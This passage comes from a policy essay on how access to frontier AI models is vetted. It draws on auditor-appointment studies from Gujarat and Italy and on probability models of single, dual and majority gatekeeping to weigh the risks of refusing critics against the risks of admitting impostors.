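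| White House list of trusted partners | Federal agencies, in secret | Developers and officials | Federal agencies | The president | Nobody | None known |
| Article 40 of the Digital Services Act | EU lawmakers and the Commission | National coordinator | Member states | Courts | The platform | Written reasons; court review |
| Social Science One | Academics, with Facebook having a say in the topic | Academic commission | Foundations | Facebook, on agreed grounds | Facebook, by agreement only | No known appeal |
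| Congressional press galleries | Correspondents, with Congress's approval | Elected correspondents | Congress pays the staff | Congress | Congress | Complaint to Congress; no court review |
| German press card | Press council and interior ministers | Six associations | The associations | Unclear | Nobody | Journalists can offer other proof |
| American Bar Association's ratings of judges | The association's committee | The same committee | The association and its volunteers | The president and Senate may ignore a rating | Nobody | Nominees can answer adverse findings |
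| British government data | UK Statistics Authority | The Authority's staff and panel | The state | The department that holds the data | Nobody | Summaries of rejections; appeals on procedure |
| Biological AI tools (proposals) | The tool's host, or NTI's framework | The host, in one plan after an employer vouches | Hosts and employers | The host | Nobody | Left to each host |
| Safe harbor for researchers (proposal) | Partner universities and nonprofits | The same partners | The partners | The developer, by choosing its partners | The developer, if it signs up | Reasons, if the developer keeps the decision |

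Only two designs, Article 40 and the congressional galleries, let an outsider choose the recipients and require someone else to admit them. Congress can overrule the correspondents it relies on, so only Article 40 legally binds a private company to an outsider's choice.

### Appointment and payment: the trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on appointment and payment comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to file a yearly environmental audit, and for years each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

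Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random draw, 233 of these plants entered the new system for two years, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

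- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

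Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of plants above the limit, while re-checks found 59% above it. They reported 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for such an audit, less than the estimated cost of doing the work properly, so some auditors had probably not measured anything.

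Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so it is unlikely that the trial had simply attracted better auditors.

The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator usually cut off a plant's electricity or threatened closure only for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had less to fear from an honest auditor. They estimate benefits of $7,300 and costs of $1,300 per plant, but call the figures far from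 definitive.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. In 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software so that neither auditors nor officials could influence the match. Plants now pay for their audits again, at a fixed cost, according to J-PAL. They paid nothing in the trial, so the trial didn't test this version. But it follows the sensible principle that an interested party's money does less harm when that party can't choose who receives it or how much.

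### Italian mayors and their auditors

Italy tried random appointment on a larger scale. Until 2011, its mayors chose the auditors who checked their budgets. A reform that year replaced this with a random draw, which municipalities adopted between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that switched early with those that switched later. The comparison is fairly convincing because the timing depended on when existing auditors' terms happened to expire, though it is not a randomized trial.

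Mayors and auditors were close before the reform, when 31% of auditors lived in the municipality they audited, 57% got a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterward, all three figures were about 1% or lower. Municipalities with randomly drawn auditors increased their debt repayments by 9% and their net budget surplus by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

The improvement was larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. Vannutelli treats this as suggestive evidence that auditors had been trying to please the mayor who might reappoint them. Members of a vetting panel could also hope for reappointment, which a single fixed term would rule out. The reform was partly reversed in December 2019, when large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

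### What carries over to vetting

The auditors in Gujarat judged the plants that paid them, and an auditor who wants to please the payer is lenient. A gatekeeper paid by a developer judges other people on the developer's behalf, so wanting to please the developer would make it harsh toward the developer's critics and perhaps generous toward its customers.

Assigning each application at random to one of several approved reviewers could still help. It would stop a developer from sending a critic's application to the strictest reviewer and an impostor from choosing the most careless one. It would help much less if every reviewer depended on the same industry for work, since they would all have the same reason to avoid offending it.

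A flat fee also suits vetting, because the reviewer earns the same whether they approve or refuse an applicant. The size of the fee matters too, because checking whether a small newsroom can protect its accounts takes hours of skilled work, and an underpaid reviewer could avoid that work by refusing anyone unfamiliar.

Re-checks would be the hardest part to copy, because an engineer can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but no measurement can show whether a rejected reporter would have used a model responsibly. A second panel could decide a random sample of applications without seeing the first panel's decisions. That would reveal inconsistent decisions, but not a prejudice that both panels share.

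An oversight body might learn more by submitting test applications. It could send in pairs of applications from people with equal credentials, only one of whom had criticized the developer, and compare the decisions. It could also send harmless impostors with convincing documents to see how many were approved. Modern identity checks would make such tests hard to run, and someone would have to guarantee that the fake applicants never used the access.

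A bonus for accuracy could give gatekeepers a reason to refuse more people, because it would depend on known mistakes, and wrongful refusals mostly stay hidden.

In Gujarat, the regulator wanted accurate readings and could punish plants that broke the law. Vetting also needs someone in the regulator's role who wants correct decisions. A developer is poorly suited to that role when the applicant is investigating it, as is a government when the applicant is suing it.

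### How many gates

Good appointment rules reduce the risk of a biased gatekeeper but don't remove it, which is a reason to use more than one gatekeeper. Suppose that each gatekeeper wrongly refuses a legitimate critic 20% of the time and wrongly admits an impostor 5% of the time, and that they err independently. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for any AI program.

If both gates must approve, the critic gets in 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and is refused 36% of the time. The impostor has to fool both gates, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). If approval from either gate is enough, the critic is refused only when both gates refuse, or 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Both gates catch the impostor 90.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), so the impostor gets in 9.75% of the time.

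With three gates and a majority rule, the critic is denied access if exactly two gates refuse (3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 9.6%) or all three do (0.8%), a total chance of 10.4%. The same calculation gives the impostor a 0.725% chance of getting access.

An interested party may also control one gate. In the last two columns, one gate either always refuses the critic or always admits the impostor, while any other gates keep the original error rates:

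| Rule | Critic refused | Impostor admitted | Critic refused when one gate always refuses | Impostor admitted when one gate always admits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gate | 20% | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Two gates, both must agree | 36% | 0.25% | 100% | 5% |
| Two gates, either suffices | 4% | 9.75% | 20% | 100% |
| Three gates, two must agree | 10.4% | 0.725% | 36% | 9.75% |

Under the majority rule, a captured gate changes how many of the other two must approve. If it always refuses the critic, both of the others must approve, which gives the figure of 36%. If it always admits the impostor, approval from either of the others is enough, which gives 9.75%. These losses are considerable, but the captured gate cannot decide any case alone, whereas each of the other two rules lets it decide one kind of case alone.

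The two kinds of capture are not equally likely. A developer has an obvious reason to keep critics out and little reason to let impostors in. A foreign intelligence service would want impostors admitted and would have little interest in excluding critics, and it might find a small press association easier to infiltrate than an AI company.

Economists have long known the trade-off between the two-gate rules. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations in which one approval is enough with those in which a project needs two. The first kind accepts more bad projects, and the second rejects more good ones. Applied to access, their result is that requiring both approvals is better when

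α × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − α) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

Here α is the share of applicants who are genuine, x₁ is the benefit of admitting a genuine one, and x₂ is the harm from admitting an impostor. A single gate approves a genuine applicant with probability p₁ and an impostor with probability p₂.

With the illustrative rates, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.16 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.0475. If ten critics apply for every impostor, requiring both approvals makes sense only when one impostor does at least about 34 times as much harm as one critic does good. The right number of gates depends on the kind of access, because that ratio is easy to believe for a model that can break into a power company by itself but hard to believe when the applicant only wants to run more tests on a public model.

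Requiring approval from two of three gates seems to reduce both errors compared with a single gate, but it takes three reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, list the hours committees use among their drawbacks, and those hours would matter to a newsroom with a deadline. Majority rule also helps critics only if each gate decides their cases correctly more than half the time. If every gate refused critics 60% of the time, the two-of-three rule would refuse them 64.8% of the time.

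Some programs can soften a refusal by approving part of a request. Anthropic gives applicants for its upper tiers the lower tier they qualify for while it finishes the review. That would help a security team, but would be of little use to a newsroom that needed the upper tier to answer its question.

### When gates share information or pressure

Real gatekeepers often use the same evidence. Three panels might all ask the developer how dangerous a model is, or look up a company in the same business register. An impostor who gets a false entry into that register would fool all three.

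Suppose that in half of all cases the gates see the same evidence and make the same decision, and that in the other half they decide independently. If two gates must both agree, the impostor's chance of admission rises more than tenfold, from 0.25% to about 2.6%. If two of three must agree, it rises from 0.725% to about 2.9%. If either of two gates can admit an applicant, the critic's risk of refusal triples from 4% to 12%. If the gates always make the same decision, every rule gives the same result as a single gate but costs more.

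A second gate therefore adds most when it checks something different from the first. An editor can confirm that a reporter works for a newspaper, a technical body can inspect the newspaper's login system, and a funder can confirm who pays for the project. Each could be wrong without making the others wrong. But if an applicant must satisfy all three, the decision has to be unanimous, and unanimity rules have a high rate of refusal.

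Shared pressure can be worse, because people apply it deliberately in the cases where they want a particular answer. A government that funds universities and also licenses lawyers' organizations could pressure both at once. A developer could threaten to stop working with any panel that admits a certain critic. Once two of three gates yield, refusal is certain, just as it would be with one captured gate. Giving the gates different funders and appointing bodies protects against this better than adding more gates.

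A count of gates must also include informal ones. If a developer has no duty to supply access, an applicant needs its agreement as well as the panel's, however independent the panel is. The developer can therefore ensure that a critic is refused. British researchers face this problem with government departments, and Facebook's academic partners faced it with the company. The White House order has developers and officials select trusted partners together, which in practice may give each a veto.

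### Three test applicants

An average error rate hides the cases that matter most, because different gatekeepers have different adversaries. These cases include a newsroom investigating the developer, an NGO suing the government, and an impostor with convincing documents. One NGO, Protect Democracy, is already suing over the rules for trusted partners, though it is not known to have asked for access to a model.

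| Who decides | Newsroom investigating the developer | NGO suing the government | Impostor with good papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has to explain its investigation to the subject | Better placed, unless officials share the decision | May pass at first, but the developer can watch for misuse |
| Government list | Needs an official or a developer to favor it | Asks its opponent in court for a favor | Intelligence agencies might expose it |
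| Regulator under published law | Usually needs a university partner, but the company must then supply | Has legal protection if it does research | Needs a false affiliation, funding record and security plan |
| Academic commission with a company's consent | Might join a scholar's project; the company can delay | Might join too, and the government has no formal role | Expert reviewers would probably notice thin research |
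| Press body | Can prove that it is genuine without revealing the story | Usually outside the press body's remit | A borrowed login defeats a check on the card |
| Bar association | Only its lawyers qualify | Its lawyers qualify, though the bar may come under attack | A real license says little about the client |
| British-style panel | The developer, as holder of the model, could refuse | The department it is suing could refuse | A secure facility limits what it can take |
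| Employer vouching to a host | A university may fear losing the developer's money | A university may fear losing federal grants | A front institution could vouch for it |
| Universities and nonprofits under a safe harbor | Works if the developer accepts its sponsor | Works if the sponsor doesn't depend on the government | The developer can trace misuse to the sponsor |

Existing programs handle impostors better than any other kind of applicant. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a link to a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This stops an applicant who relies on a doctored image, but it may not stop a criminal group that buys a small testing company with a real registration and keeps its certified staff. Monitoring after approval is the better defense against such a group, though it requires the developer's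 logs.

For the other two applicants, it matters which institutions hold the gates. Anthropic's highest tier involves both the company and the US government. If each could block an application and always refused its own critic, neither the newsroom nor the NGO would ever get in, however fair the other reviewer was. (Neither is likely to need the right to test attacks on a power grid, but a developer could use the same joint review for other kinds of access.)

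If an independent body is added and applicants need two approvals out of three, the newsroom loses the developer's vote and needs both of the others. At the illustrative rates, its risk of refusal is 36%. The NGO loses the government's vote and faces the same risk. An organization in conflict with both the developer and the government is still certain to be refused. Three bodies with no stake in either dispute would refuse each of these applicants only 10.4% of the time.

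Letting either of two bodies approve applicants would serve the critics best, but it would also give an impostor two chances. A developer that did not trust the weaker body would have a fair argument for refusing to provide access. That argument would be weaker if the rules varied by type of access. Approval from either body might be enough for protection against account suspensions, while access to a model with fewer safeguards would require approval from both.

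### When the state can forbid supply

All these calculations assume that the developer may lawfully supply anyone who passes. A state that can prohibit supply can veto applicants whom the private gates have approved. If it always does so, critics will be refused however many private gatekeepers are added. Even under the rule most favorable to them, where passing either of two gates is enough, their chance of refusal rises from 4% to 100%.

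The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, was such a veto, and it worked within hours. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute at New York University, called the ban chaotic and suggested it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. Courts, publicity and foreign jurisdictions can each restrain this power to some extent.

A court could have found the June order unlawful. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review suggests that export-control law is a poor fit for the order. A model's future answers do not yet exist, and the Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access is not a release. The department could in principle have listed the models themselves as controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

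A good legal argument against government controls helps only if someone brings it to court in time. Anthropic negotiated, and the controls ended after 18 days. A developer that wants government contracts has little reason to spend years in court defending a newspaper's access to its model, especially if the newspaper would use that access to investigate the developer. The newspaper may have no right of its own to the model. CNN and two other outlets got their White House passes back three days after suing, because they could base their claims on credentials they already held. A law that gave approved recipients a right to access would give them similar grounds to sue, though judges often defer to the government on national security.

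If American courts treated a model's software or answers as constitutionally protected speech, officials who restricted them would probably have to apply clear standards, decide promptly and justify each refusal to a judge. Courts have not settled whether either is protected.

Publicity makes a veto politically harder to use but doesn't remove it. Stan reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework. Allen lists declarations supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit from Justin Hendrix, who edits the news site Tech Policy Press, and Josh Becker, a California state senator. The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. But it later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A lawsuit for information can become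 much less useful if the information arrives after the model is obsolete.

A vetting body could itself create some publicity by regularly reporting how many applicants it had approved, how many had received access, and whether a developer or a government had blocked the rest. These totals would not reveal what anyone was investigating. Even if the government forbade a developer to explain a refusal, the totals would still show that some approved applicants had not received access.

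Having gates in several jurisdictions helps only if those jurisdictions offer alternative sources of AI models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, on the day CNBC reported that officials were dictating access to American models. Kimi K3 matched or beat Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A security team that lost access to an American model could use a foreign one for some of its work, but a newsroom investigating Anthropic would need to test Claude itself.

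Each government that can forbid access adds a veto. If three governments each independently had a 20% chance of blocking the same critic, there would be a 48.8% chance that at least one did. A European regulator's approval would not have restored access to Fable in June, because the American order covered all foreign nationals. The EU could fine a company for withholding data that EU law requires it to share, but the company would then have to choose which government to disobey.

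Foreign regulators have more leverage over records that a company keeps in their territory. If OpenAI's Irish company holds the data that a vetted researcher requests, an American ban on using a model would not necessarily cover that data. Journalists and researchers in different countries could also divide an investigation, with those who still have access running the tests and sharing the results. The developer's terms would have to allow this, and the work would stop if the government cut off the partner with access.
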